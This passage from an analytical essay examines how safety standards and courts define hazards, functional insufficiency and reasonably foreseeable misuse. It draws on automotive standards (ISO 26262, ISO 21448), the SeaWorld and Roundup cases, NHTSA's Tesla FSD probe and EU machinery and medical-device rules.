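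The case for narrow definitions is that engineers can test against them. A company that makes brake controllers can introduce a fault and measure whether the car still stops. It cannot run a comparable test for harm to society, and it has no control over where a robotaxi company sends its cars. Narrow definitions also divide the work between standards. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, ISO 21448 with dangerous behaviour in a system that has not failed, and UL 4600 with the vehicle as a whole. If each standard covered everything, suppliers might repeat one another's analyses and still be unsure who had to fix a problem.

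Koopman and Widen accept part of this argument. They would let ISO 26262 keep more restrictive terms, as long as companies using broader ones could still conform to it. They also suggest writing specific rules to cover some social harms. For example, a robotaxi would have to leave the travel lanes when a fire truck with its siren on is nearby, which testers could check on a test track.

Other harms on their list are much harder to turn into a duty. They worry that robotaxis will draw passengers away from public transport, which is safer than driving. More people could die as a result, but no change to a car's software would prevent this, and a city's transport department is better placed to respond. The proposal also depends on deciding which "stakeholders" have requirements that count, which could be as contentious as defining harm.

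Koopman and Widen's wider definition suits the company that puts the vehicle on the road better than the firms that supply its parts, because that company decides where the cars operate and what they do after a crash. Koopman and Widen also have a good reason to change the text rather than rely on engineers to read the old words broadly, since companies that want only to comply have an incentive to choose the reading that costs least to meet.

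### "Recognized hazards" at work

US workplace law restricts the word *hazard* differently. The *general duty clause* of the Occupational Safety and Health Act requires employers to keep their workplaces free of any "recognized hazard" that is killing or seriously injuring workers, or is likely to. The clause allows the government to act where no specific safety standard exists, as was the case for work with killer whales.

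In February 2010 a killer whale named Tilikum pulled the trainer Dawn Brancheau into a pool during a show at SeaWorld in Orlando, and she died. The Labor Department cited SeaWorld under the general duty clause, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the citation 2–1 in *SeaWorld of Florida, LLC v. Perez* (2014). The government had to prove that an activity presented a hazard, that the employer or its industry recognised it, that it was likely to cause or did cause death or serious harm, and that there was a feasible way to remove or materially reduce it. SeaWorld disputed recognition and feasibility.

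SeaWorld argued that it had controlled the danger by training its whales and teaching staff to spot signs of aggression. The majority treated these precautions as evidence that the company knew of the danger. Tilikum had killed a trainer at another park in 1991, and SeaWorld allowed only a team of experienced trainers to work with him. Its incident reports described whales biting trainers and pulling them into the water, sometimes without warning signs. The majority also considered protective measures feasible, because after Brancheau's death SeaWorld had put distance or barriers between Tilikum and his trainers and stopped deep-water performances with all its whales. The trainers' acceptance of the risk made no difference, because Congress had placed the duty on the employer.

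This reasoning may give employers a motive to keep fewer records. The clause limits that motive by also counting what the industry knows, although this helps less when only a few companies do the same work.

Judge Kavanaugh, who later joined the Supreme Court, dissented. He relied on *Pelron*, a 1986 case about a chemical plant. In that case, the commission that reviews workplace citations held that the normal activities of an inherently dangerous industry cannot be a recognized hazard, because the employer could never remove the risk. Kavanaugh argued that close contact with whales was part of SeaWorld's show, just as tackling is part of football. The Labor Department said it would not ban tackling, and he saw no consistent reason for it to treat whale shows differently. He thought Congress, the states and injury lawsuits could deal with dangerous entertainment instead.

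The majority replied that *Pelron* concerned dangers that an employer cannot prevent, whereas SeaWorld could keep its whales performing behind barriers. It did not rule on the football comparison because SeaWorld had not shown that it raised that argument before the commission.

The majority had the better argument about SeaWorld, which never claimed that the restrictions would hurt its profits. But the majority did not settle how to tell an essential danger from a removable one. Kavanaugh's exception has the same weakness as the definition in ISO 26262. Both leave out dangers that arise when an activity or product works as intended, and the company has considerable freedom to describe what it intended. SeaWorld could call a trainer lying beside a whale essential to its show, just as a football league can call tackling essential to the game.

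### Glyphosate and the difference between hazard and risk

A hazard can exist even where the risk is tiny. Boiling water in a locked laboratory is a potential source of harm even though no child can reach it. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classifies hazards in this sense. It judges how strong the evidence is that something can cause cancer, but does not estimate how many people will get cancer at the doses they encounter. Some rules for advanced AI likewise treat a model's dangerous capabilities as potential sources of harm.

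In 2015 IARC classified glyphosate, the weedkiller in Monsanto's Roundup, as "probably carcinogenic to humans". The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has consistently refused to require a cancer warning on the label. According to Legal Planet's *Roundup at the Supreme Court* (2026), the EPA's position is that glyphosate is not carcinogenic, so the two agencies disagree about the hazard itself. *Roundup Litigation* (Drabiak, 2019) compares IARC's classification with an EPA risk assessment, but the distinction between hazard and risk does not fully explain the disagreement.

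California requires businesses to warn people about chemicals on a state list, which includes glyphosate because of IARC's finding. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled that the First Amendment barred California from forcing companies to give a cancer warning on such a disputed scientific question. Shoppers who see a cancer warning will probably take it as a statement about their own risk, even if it is based on a finding about hazard.

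In an injury case, a hazard classification can still help show that a manufacturer should have known of a danger, though it cannot by itself show that the product caused a particular person's cancer. In *Hardeman*, a Roundup user's lawsuit, the Ninth Circuit held that the trial judge could admit IARC's classification along with three regulators' rejections of it (opinion attached to Supreme Court petition, Monsanto 2021).

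The US Supreme Court has closed off much of this litigation. John Durnell had used Roundup for two decades when doctors diagnosed him with non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a blood cancer. He sued Monsanto in Missouri, and a jury awarded him $1.25 million because the company had failed to warn him. His failure-to-warn claim relied largely on IARC's finding. Monsanto appealed, arguing that the federal pesticide statute bars states from imposing labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" federal ones.

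In June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 7–2 for Monsanto in *Monsanto Company v. John L. Durnell* (2026), with Justices Jackson and Gorsuch dissenting. It reversed the Missouri judgment and sent the case back to the state appeals court. The EPA had registered Roundup and decided that its label did not need a cancer warning. Faegre Drinker (2026) explains that the Court treated this decision as a federal labelling requirement, which a state cannot alter through its own rules or through lawsuits. Durnell's claim would have required Monsanto to add a warning, so federal law blocked it.

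Justice Kavanaugh, who wrote the majority opinion, had named state injury law in the SeaWorld case as one of the proper checks on dangerous shows. Here he held that a federal agency's decision overrode state injury law. The two positions are compatible, because the pesticide statute expressly limits what states may require on a label. But jurors who find IARC's view of the hazard more convincing than the EPA's can no longer award damages on that basis for a missing label warning.

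The ruling concerns labels, so it does not by itself defeat a claim that the weedkiller's formula was defective. People have continued to file claims, according to The Regulatory Review's *EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels Reign Supreme* (2026), and a Missouri judge gave preliminary approval to a $7.25 billion class settlement, with a further hearing set for August 2026.

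## Insufficiency in a system that works as designed

Low sun can dazzle a car's camera so that the car fails to detect a truck ahead, even though the lens is intact and the software runs as written. An analysis under ISO 26262 could miss this danger because nothing has malfunctioned. ISO 21448 fills this gap by covering the *safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF), the absence of unreasonable risk from a system's own limits rather than its faults.

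### A separate standard, by a close vote

The gap became apparent between 2016 and 2018, while ISO's road-vehicle committee was revising ISO 26262. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) explains that the limits of a car's equipment could make it violate its safety goals even when nothing has failed, and that a working group formed to address this. The committee originally intended the group's work to be Part 14 of ISO 26262, but its scope and complexity delayed the revised standard, according to Automotive IQ's *Rethinking Autonomous Vehicle Functional Safety Standards*.

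Few first-hand accounts exist of the decision to create a separate standard. Kurt Shuler, a marketing executive at the chip-technology company Arteris, called it a "close vote" and said that sceptics had questioned the need for the standard (Arteris, "AV Safety Ventures Beyond ISO 26262", *EE Times* article, 2019). Riccardo Mariani, Intel's chief functional safety technologist, supported it. "We don't think ISO 26262 is enough," he told Yoshida, citing accidents such as Uber's (Yoshida, *AV Safety Ventures Beyond ISO 26262*, 2019). Schnellbach and Griessnig write that the working group acted because assisted driving posed new risks that no international standard had addressed as a whole (*Development of the ISO 21448*, 2019).

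The sceptics had a reasonable case, because a camera that can't cope with glare looks rather like a *systematic fault*, which is a mistake that a company builds into every unit, such as a software bug. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) acknowledges that readers could see it that way. ISO treats the two separately because ISO 26262 covers departures from an intended function that is assumed to be safe, while a limit like the camera's calls for other remedies, such as testing more driving scenarios or restricting when the function works.

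*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that this separation requires companies to keep two sets of analyses consistent. Some problems also fall on both sides of the boundary. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives the example of a cracked lens that lets moisture condense, which combines a hardware fault with an environmental one. A sensor that drifts out of calibration with age could fall under either standard.

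Still, the separate standard is probably worth the extra paperwork. Under ISO 26262, a company may decide that a perception module needs only ordinary quality management, but *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) points out that such a module can fail to identify an object on the road even when nothing has broken.

ISO first issued the text in January 2019 as ISO/PAS 21448. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a quicker kind of document for meeting urgent demand from industry. ISO must turn it into a full standard within six years or withdraw it, as *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) explains. The 2019 edition had 54 pages and was mainly for emergency braking and driver assistance at Levels 1 and 2. The full standard, published in June 2022, has 181 pages and extends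 to Level 5, at which a car never needs a driver.

ISO 21448 already has some legal force. A United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping requires assessors of such systems to be competent in the standard. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) reports that Germany's regulation on autonomous vehicles demands a state-of-the-art safety assessment and accepts compliance with ISO 21448 as sufficient. The committee's definitions can therefore affect whether a vehicle model is allowed on the road.

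### From glare to a crash

*Functional insufficiency* covers two kinds of shortcoming. An *insufficiency of specification* is a gap or mistake in the designers' description of what the system should do. For example, designers might specify that a remotely driven car must brake whenever it loses its connection. The car brakes as specified, and the driver behind runs into it. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025) classifies this braking fallback as an insufficiency of specification because the situation is foreseeable and the fallback cannot handle it safely.

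A *performance insufficiency* is a limit on what the equipment can do. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) gives as examples a front radar with a short range and a computer with too little processing power.

Either kind can remain inactive for years until a *triggering condition* activates it. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (2024) lists light glare, weather and unusual road users among these conditions. According to *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), the condition activates an insufficiency in one element of the system, the element produces a wrong output, and the output contributes to hazardous behaviour by the whole vehicle.

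With low sun, the chain runs like this:

1. Glare falls on the camera (the triggering condition).
2. The camera cannot distinguish a pale truck from the bright sky (the performance insufficiency).
3. The software reports an empty lane (the wrong output).
4. The car holds its speed towards the truck (the hazardous behaviour).
5. The driver does not brake in time, and the car hits the truck.

An accident can involve several insufficiencies. In an example from Putze and colleagues, an automated car follows a truck with sheets of ice on its roof. The car's sensors can only partly observe the load, so the car doesn't drop back. When the ice falls, the evasive manoeuvre its designers specified is inadequate. The Cruise dragging arguably combined both kinds too, since the software failed to detect the woman under the car and the design let the car move off before it had established where she was.

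According to Salem and colleagues, ISO 21448 gives general guidelines for identifying performance insufficiencies but refers to no method for identifying insufficiencies of specification. This omission is awkward because an instruction missing from the specification may come to light only after a crash, whereas a laboratory can measure a performance limit such as a camera's range.

The definitions are also circular. They all depend on the term *hazardous behaviour*, which neither ISO 21448 nor ISO 26262 defines. The diagrams in ISO 21448 show it as the result of functional insufficiencies, but the definition of functional insufficiency already relies on hazardous behaviour. Putze and colleagues conclude that the standard does not clearly define even SOTIF, its central objective. They would remove the circularity by using Guide 51's general definition of a hazard and calling any behaviour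 hazardous if it can lead to one.

### How misuse moved inside the definition

The 2019 and 2022 editions treat a careless driver differently.

| | ISO/PAS 21448 (2019) | ISO 21448 (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Causes of hazards in the definition of SOTIF | Functional insufficiencies, or reasonably foreseeable misuse | Functional insufficiencies only |
| Role of misuse | A separate cause, which can also set off a hazardous event directly | A possible triggering condition; failure to deal with indirect misuse is also part of the definition of insufficiency |
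| What activates the danger | "Triggering events" | "Triggering conditions" |

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019) included both the driver's misuse and the system's limits in its definition of SOTIF. In 2022 the committee removed misuse from that definition and added part of it to the definitions of both kinds of insufficiency. Koopman and Widen quote the new wording, under which a performance insufficiency includes an "inability to prevent or detect and mitigate reasonably foreseeable indirect misuse".

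*Direct* misuse can itself set off hazardous behaviour, as when a driver wrongly believes the system is on and lets go of the wheel. *Indirect* misuse makes hazardous behaviour harder to control. For example, a driver reading a text message is less likely to brake when the camera misses a truck, although the texting did not cause the camera to miss it.

Suppose the car has a cabin camera meant to monitor the driver's attention, but it doesn't work when the driver wears sunglasses. Under the 2019 edition, the company's engineers could record two causes of a crash, a limit of the forward camera and an inattentive driver. Under the 2022 edition, the cabin camera's failure to detect the inattention is an insufficiency in its own right. The engineers have to treat it as a shortcoming of the product and consider a better camera, a louder alarm or a rule that switches the system off.

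That moves responsibility towards the maker, though less than the change in wording might suggest. The 2019 edition already required companies to consider foreseeable misuse, and a table in the 2022 introduction still lists misuse as an "external factor". The standard still excludes deliberate feature abuse, and neither edition determines who pays for an injury. But a plaintiff's lawyer who obtains the engineering file may now find the driver's inattention recorded as something the car failed to handle, which will make it harder for the company to argue to a jury that the driver was solely to blame.

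The drafters explained the change only briefly, writing in the foreword to the 2022 edition that they had reworked the definitions "in particular to clarify the hazard model". A draft balloted between January and April 2021 supports this explanation. In it, ISO (2021) already defined SOTIF by insufficiencies alone and called direct misuse a triggering condition, but still discussed correct and incorrect use as separate cases. The committee may simply have wanted one chain of causes instead of two, and the shift in responsibility may have been a by-product.

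A second edition is now under way. DIN's *Road vehicles*, the German standards body's project page, gives a start date of 14 October 2025 and names the same working group. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* shows that the project reached the working-draft stage on 3 July 2026, with the same scope as the 2022 edition. The group could rewrite the definition of performance insufficiency without changing the scope, so carmakers who dislike the words about indirect misuse still have a chance to remove them.

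### Tesla's Full Self-Driving in glare, fog and dust

Full Self-Driving (FSD) is Tesla's driver-assistance system for city streets and highways. In mid-2021 Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone. It also introduced a *degradation detection system*, software meant to detect when the cameras' view is impaired and alert the driver.

NHTSA opened an investigation, PE24031, in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility. It had identified nine such crashes, one fatal, when it closed the first stage of the investigation on 18 March 2026. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026) describes the problem as a failure of the detection system "to detect a degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately". In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its vision, or did not alert the driver until just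 before impact.

NHTSA then upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which it must complete before it can proceed with a recall (FOX 13 Seattle, *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*, 2026). The number of vehicles covered rose from about 2.4 million to 3,203,754 (NHTSA, 2026).

Tesla generally maintains that FSD is a Level 2 system that requires a fully attentive driver, as NHTSA records in a separate investigation into traffic violations. Tesla has also changed the software, starting work on an update to the detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash from seven months earlier. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, which implies that it would have made no difference in the other six. In April 2025 Tesla announced a "direct photon-counting" technique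 that it said eliminated the glare problem, but NHTSA did not know which cars had it.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent to Tesla on 2 July 2026, contains 24 requests. It asks for everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of relying on cameras. It asks why Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime. It also asks whether each of 15 public statements implies more capability than FSD has. In one, Elon Musk wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" in reply to a post about FSD's trouble with fog, rain and direct sunlight.

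The letter takes two technical definitions from SAE and none from ISO 21448. NHTSA wrote its own definition of "reduced visibility conditions", which covers only circumstances that the vehicle "cannot clear". Wipers may clear rain and headlights may clear darkness, so a crash on an ordinary wet night might not count. According to a footnote, adjusting the camera's exposure may deal with light sources. If Tesla's photon-counting works as well as the company has announced, Tesla could argue that the car can clear glare and that crashes in glare fall outside the request. The definition would be better if it covered any condition the system failed to cope with, even one it could clear in principle.

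Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September for eight of the requests, including those about the radar document, the alerts and the photon-counting. NHTSA had not ordered a recall when it granted the extension.

### Whose job is a known limit?

Tesla's best argument is that every driver-assistance system has limits, and that Level 2 is for systems whose limits the driver manages. Ordinary cruise control does not stop for red lights, and this is not considered a defect. Drivers can also see for themselves the sun glare or fog that a regulator later describes.

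But a driver who sees the fog cannot tell that the software has lost track of the car ahead. NHTSA wrote that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had inhibited FSD or that they needed to intervene. The alleged defect is therefore narrower than the camera's inability to see through glare. The agency is asking whether the car detects this problem and alerts the driver in time, which is close to ISO's "detect and mitigate".

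This leaves out how much the system relies on the driver, as a hypothetical calculation shows. Suppose a fleet drives a billion miles a year with the system on and meets blinding glare once every 10,000 miles, or 100,000 times. In one of every 100 of those encounters, the camera misses a stopped vehicle ahead, and one driver in ten then fails to brake, so there are 100 crashes. A warning that gets nine out of ten of those drivers to brake cuts the crashes to ten. Adding a radar that detects nine out of ten of the missed vehicles also cuts them to ten. The risk is the same, but drivers have to prevent 990 crashes with the warning and 90 with the radar.

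A company may well prefer the warning to additional sensors because it has to pay for sensors but not for its customers' attention. If Tesla fixed the alerts, it could satisfy NHTSA's wording without restoring radar. An injured person might still argue in court that a car with radar was a reasonable alternative design, and the document "Radar Saves Us" could then be important evidence, depending on its contents.

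The calculation also leaves out the harm from excessive warnings. If the software sounds a chime at every patch of sunlight, drivers will learn to disregard it. But if the threshold is too relaxed, the warning will come too late. NHTSA asked Tesla which changes it had made to reduce false detections and whether those changes had made the system miss more real cases. Setting the threshold is a difficult engineering problem, but only the maker has the data to solve it.

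A system can work as designed and still be defective under US vehicle-safety law. Koopman and Widen describe a recall of a driving system whose makers had programmed it to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles an hour. But not every limitation leads to a recall. NHTSA closed an investigation of Tesla's Summon feature, which lets owners move a car remotely, after Tesla released six updates that improved its detection of blocked cameras. The agency cited the low number and severity of the incidents, according to NTD's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla's Remote-Driving Feature, Citing Low Risk*.

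Robotaxis make the question easier because nobody is at the wheel, so the company can't argue that an attentive driver would have braked. Koopman and Widen recount a 2023 crash in which a Cruise robotaxi was following an articulated bus. The car tracked the front half of the bus, ignored the back half and drove into it. Cruise then recalled the software in 300 cars. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, recalled the software in about 1,200 cars in May 2025 because the cars could hit gates and chains.

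In a car with a driver, the driver should be responsible for a known limit only if an ordinary person can tell that the car has reached it and has time to act. Fog that slowly thickens on an empty road might meet that test. A camera that loses track of a stopped car at highway speed without warning the driver does not, however clearly the manual tells people to pay attention.

### Insufficiencies that start in the training data

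Designers train a machine-learning model on labelled pictures to recognise pedestrians, rather than writing out rules, so a gap in the pictures can have the same effect as a gap in the specification. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends the vehicle-safety standards to this kind of AI.

*What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) works through the case of a car that passes parked vehicles and cannot correctly predict what hidden pedestrians will do. It traces this failure to the specification, which does not mention that parked vehicles create hidden areas where pedestrians may be standing. The triggering condition is a pedestrian in such an area. Under ISO/PAS 8800, the finding leads to a requirement that the training data contain labelled examples of hidden areas.

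A company then has to show that the remedy works. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes software that turns a triggering condition, such as a blocked view or a narrow passage, into a simulated scene and logs how the system performs. The scene and the results go into the safety case as evidence that the company tested for that insufficiency. This evidence cannot prove that the company considered every condition, and a simulation of a condition such as dust is only as accurate as the programmer's understanding of it.

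This makes an insufficiency easier for outsiders to examine. A judge or regulator may struggle to say why a neural network missed a truck, but can ask how many pictures of trucks in low sun the company used to train it. NHTSA has similarly asked Tesla how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust were in the data for two versions of the software that detects poor visibility, when Tesla expanded that data, and how often each version missed a real problem or reported a false one. A low count would not prove a defect, since a model can sometimes handle conditions that were rare in its training data. But if Tesla added the examples only after the crashes, it will have difficulty arguing that drivers were responsible for managing the limit.

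## Reasonably foreseeable misuse in the standards

No company can design for everything people might do with its product, so a safety standard must specify which departures from the instructions the company has to consider. Most standards use the phrase *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, meaning use that the supplier did not intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour. A company can leave any other misuse out of its analysis, and users and bystanders then bear the risk.

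### Three editions of Guide 51

ISO and IEC have defined *reasonably foreseeable misuse* in every edition of Guide 51, and have reworded both its definition and that of *intended use* over those editions.

| Edition | What leads to misuse | What sets the intended use |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Common human behaviour, with the product's design as an inducement | The supplier's specifications and instructions, including its publicity |
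| 1999 | Readily predictable human behaviour | Information from the supplier |
| 2014 | The same, with a note that this covers all types of users | Information that comes with the product or, if there is none, generally understood patterns of use |

ISO/IEC's *Guidelines for the inclusion of safety aspects in standards* (first edition, 1990) referred to misuse "induced by the design of the product". The paint shelf on a stepladder, for example, can look like another step, so people stand on it.

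ISO/IEC removed the reference to design in 1999 and gave no reason in the foreword. The change probably widened the definition. People predictably stand on kitchen chairs, though the design does little to invite it, and the 1999 wording covers this misuse without any need to argue that the design induced it. But the change also removed a phrase that was useful to injured people. The plaintiffs in the Key Largo case argued that Autopilot invited drivers to stop paying attention, which is the kind of misuse the 1990 definition describes.

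The changes to the definition of intended use may matter just as much. Under the 1990 definition, a supplier's publicity helped to set the intended use, so if an advertisement showed someone driving with no hands on the wheel, hands-off driving was arguably intended. The 2014 definition refers to information provided "with" the product, which may not include a video on the company's website. In that case, the company would still have to consider hands-off driving because it is predictable, but could call it misuse rather than intended use.

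ISO's consumer policy committee helped prepare the 2014 edition of the guide. In it, ISO/IEC acknowledge that many suppliers may feel customers do not use products as intended, but still tell suppliers to design for known, predictable behaviour. The guide has been under periodic review since October 2024.

### How "misuse" entered machinery law

The EU's first Machinery Directive, adopted in 1989, did not use the phrase "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Britain copied the directive's safety requirements into *The Supply of Machinery (Safety) Regulations 1992* (1992), which required manufacturers to consider "uses which could reasonably be expected" and design machinery to prevent dangerous "abnormal use". The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2000) kept nearly the same words. But the 2006 directive defined reasonably foreseeable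 misuse in almost the same terms as the 1999 Guide 51.

KAN's *Reasonably foreseeable misuse*, a note from the German body that represents occupational safety in standards work, equates the new phrase with the "expected use" that manufacturers already had to consider. If that is right, behaviour that the law had treated as expected use was now called misuse, but manufacturers still had to design for it.

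The European Commission explains the definition in section 172 of its guide to the 2006 directive, last updated in April 2024. Under the guide, manufacturers must consider misuse that can be predicted from past use, accident investigations or knowledge of human behaviour, whether or not it is intentional, but they need not consider every possible misuse. The guide takes a list of causes from ISO 12100, the general standard on machinery safety. The causes include reflexes when something goes wrong, lapses of concentration, taking the easiest route, pressure to keep a machine running, and the behaviour of children.

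The Commission's examples of reasonably foreseeable misuse include an operator who uses a crane without its stabilisers and two people who work a press built for one. In another, the driver of an earthmoving truck leaves the door open in hot weather, which defeats the air filter and the noise control. Manufacturers must prevent such behaviour by technical means as far as possible, for instance with a device that stops a crane from working until its stabilisers are in position, and may use warnings only for the risk that remains.

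A new Machinery Regulation replaces the directive on 20 January 2027, according to Certifico, an Italian technical publisher. The Commission is also writing a new guide. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the four chapters approved by November 2026 cover control systems and cybersecurity, seating, vibration and overhead power lines. For now, section 172 is the Commission's fullest account of misuse in machinery law.

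### What is at stake in dropping the word

Consumer safety has moved in the opposite direction from machinery law. ISO/IEC observe in a note to the 2014 definition that people in consumer safety increasingly say "reasonably foreseeable use" to mean both intended use and foreseeable misuse.

The case for the neutral phrase is that "misuse" suggests fault before anyone has investigated. A jury that hears an engineer describe a child's "misuse" of a kettle may start by blaming the child or the parents, although the standard required the maker to expect the child's behaviour. The standard can then help the maker's lawyer, even if it was meant to protect the child.

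Dropping the word "misuse" can also narrow the duty. CEN and CENELEC's *Basic elements for a common understanding of use conditions in standards* (2021) advises drafters that reasonably foreseeable use "may or may not" include foreseeable misuse, depending on the field and the applicable law. A committee that referred only to "reasonably foreseeable use" could therefore exclude misuse by a child without openly deciding to. A careful committee would write "reasonably foreseeable use, whether or not the supplier intended it".

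The same guidance creates a bigger problem for injured people because CEN and CENELEC limit foreseeable misuse to *lawful* predictable behaviour. They classify use that the user knows to be unlawful as *abuse*, which manufacturers generally need not consider outside fields such as security. But some of the most predictable behaviour is unlawful, such as texting while driving where the law forbids it, or removing guards that workplace rules require. In its machinery guide, the Commission takes the opposite position on guards, asking manufacturers to pay particular attention to whatever might lead people to remove or defeat them.

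CEN and CENELEC made the guidance optional and offered it as possible input to a revision of Guide 51. If ISO and IEC added "lawful" to their definition, a company could cite the highway code to exclude illegal driving, a common cause of accidents, from reasonably foreseeable misuse, even though the existing penalties for drivers do not protect pedestrians.

### Medical devices and "use error"

Makers of medical devices follow a usability standard, IEC 62366, first published in 2007. It uses the term *use error* instead of "user error" because mistakes with a device often come from its design rather than from carelessness. For example, a nurse may enter ten times the correct dose because the decimal point on a pump's screen is too faint. Under the current definition, a use error is something a user does or fails to do that leads to a result different from what the manufacturer intended or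 the user expected. The term doesn't settle who was at fault, so an investigator has reason to examine the screen's design as well as the nurse's actions.

The 2015 edition of the standard, IEC 62366-1, separates use error from *abnormal use*, which it defines as a conscious, intentional act or omission that violates normal use and that the manufacturer has no further reasonable way to control through the user interface. Johner Institute, a consultancy for device makers, lists sabotage, gross negligence and deliberate disregard of safety information as examples. It also describes a hospital technician who switches off a ventilator's alarms because they are distracting.

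Johner Institute finds it mysterious that the committee made control part of the definition, but this condition may be the definition's most useful part. If a ventilator keeps sounding false alarms, staff have a motive to disable the alarms, and a maker that could have reduced the false ones still had reasonable controls available. Without the condition, the maker could disregard the staff's action because it was deliberate. Device makers must also consider foreseeable misuse under their risk management standard, ISO 14971. *Reasonably foreseeable misuse*, a glossary entry from Serbia's standards institute (ISS), gives the same definition as ISO 14971 and includes a note that such misuse "can be intentional or unintentional".

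"Abnormal use" thus has nearly opposite effects in the two fields. Machinery makers must prevent it when it is foreseeable and dangerous, while device makers' responsibility for the interface does not extend to it. An engineer who moves from hospital beds to forklifts could easily apply the wrong meaning.

### Vehicles and "feature abuse"

ISO 21448 covers direct misuse, which can set off hazardous behaviour, and indirect misuse, which makes that behaviour harder to control. It excludes *feature abuse*. The 2019 edition used that term for intentional alterations to how a system operates. In 2022 the committee changed this to deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use. The new wording could cover much more. For example, a driver who watches a film while the car steers has not altered the system but has deliberately done something the manual forbids.

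Carmakers could try to exploit the exclusion of feature abuse. The more firmly a manual forbids drivers to take their eyes off the road, the more easily a company could argue that doing so violates the intended use and that it need not design for it. A warning would then replace a design measure, which Guide 51 does not allow. Most engineers probably don't read the exclusion so broadly, because that reading would leave little for the rules on indirect misuse to cover. The committee now revising the standard could settle how far the exclusion extends by limiting feature abuse to tampering, or by adding the medical standard's condition that the maker has no reasonable means left to control the risk.

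### Four hard cases

The table applies each field's terms to the same cases, with some stretching where the product belongs to another field.

| Case | Machinery | Medical devices | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user drops a phone and reaches for it | Foreseeable misuse | Use error, if the lapse changes the result | Indirect misuse |
| A child operates an adult's machine | Foreseeable misuse | Use error, if the child does not know the rules | Direct misuse, if the child can switch the system on |
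| A user removes a guard or disables an alarm | Foreseeable misuse, if experience makes it predictable | Abnormal use, if no reasonable control remains | Probably feature abuse |
| A driver hangs a weight on the steering wheel to fool its sensor | Foreseeable misuse, because it defeats a protective device | Abnormal use, if no reasonable control remains | Feature abuse |

Makers in all three fields are expected to deal with careless people and children, but the standards differ on people who defeat a safeguard on purpose. Machinery makers must consider whether the behaviour is predictable, and device makers must consider whether they could still do something about it. Carmakers may not have to consider the behaviour further once they have established that it was deliberate.

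In 2018 a California company was selling the "Autopilot Buddy", a weight that clipped to the rim of a Tesla's steering wheel. Autopilot checked for the driver's hands by sensing a slight turning force on the wheel. The weight imitated that force, so the car stopped reminding the driver to hold on. The company advertised this as reducing the car's "nagging".

In June 2018 NHTSA sent the company a cease-and-desist letter, giving it until the end of the month to certify that it had stopped marketing, selling and distributing the device in the United States. The company's website had described the device as for track use only, but that disclaimer did not satisfy NHTSA. Heidi King, the agency's deputy administrator, said that a product intended to circumvent vehicle safety and driver attentiveness was unacceptable. According to the trade press, the device was back on sale within months as a phone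 holder.

The seller of the steering wheel weight tried twice to avoid regulation by relabeling it, first as track equipment and then as a phone holder. NHTSA was right to judge the device by what it did rather than by what the seller said it was for. However, NHTSA's letter did not require Tesla to do anything, and a driver could get the same effect by wedging an orange in the wheel.

By then a company was openly selling a product for this behaviour, so Tesla could hardly have called it unpredictable. Predictability would not matter under the feature-abuse exclusion, but it would matter a great deal under the machinery rules. The new regulation, as published by EUR-Lex, requires that protective devices "not be easy to by-pass", as British rules did in 1992. The medical test would depend on whether Tesla could still have applied a reasonable control. It probably could have, at least in cars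 with a cabin camera, which Tesla began using to monitor drivers' attention in 2021.

### Should the maker bear the cost?

The argument for making the manufacturer responsible has four premises, although people often leave the last one unstated:

1. The behaviour is predictable.
2. The maker can cheaply design against it.
3. Warnings often fail to prevent it.
4. Whoever can prevent an injury most cheaply should bear its cost.

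The fourth premise comes from the economic analysis of law. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi used the term "cheapest cost avoider" for the party that can prevent an accident at the lowest cost. The premise gives a company a reason to spend $1 on a part that prevents $10 worth of injuries.

Critics of the first premise say that predictable behaviour can still be blameworthy. Some drivers will predictably speed, but few people think carmakers should pay for every speeding crash. This is a good objection to making the maker pay the whole cost, but a weaker one to making the maker consider the behaviour, which is all that the standards require. It also has little force when the injured person is a bystander, who is not to blame, or a worker whose employer wanted a machine's guard removed to speed up production. In the latter case, the employer may deserve more blame than either the worker or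 the maker.

A company might also avoid learning how customers misuse its product so that it foresees less of the misuse. Suppose the maker of an internet-connected saw finds from its logs that customers work without the guard in 8% of sessions. If it stops collecting the logs, it can later say that it did not know. Studying users also creates documents that lawyers can quote, much as the government used SeaWorld's incident reports against the company.

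The standards partly guard against companies avoiding evidence of misuse. ISO/IEC refer to the collective experience of users, not just one supplier's knowledge, and warn that an absence of recorded incidents does not necessarily mean low risk. But the maker of a new product may hold the only useful data. A court or regulator should therefore ask what the maker would have learned from reasonable monitoring, so that companies don't benefit from switching off their logs.

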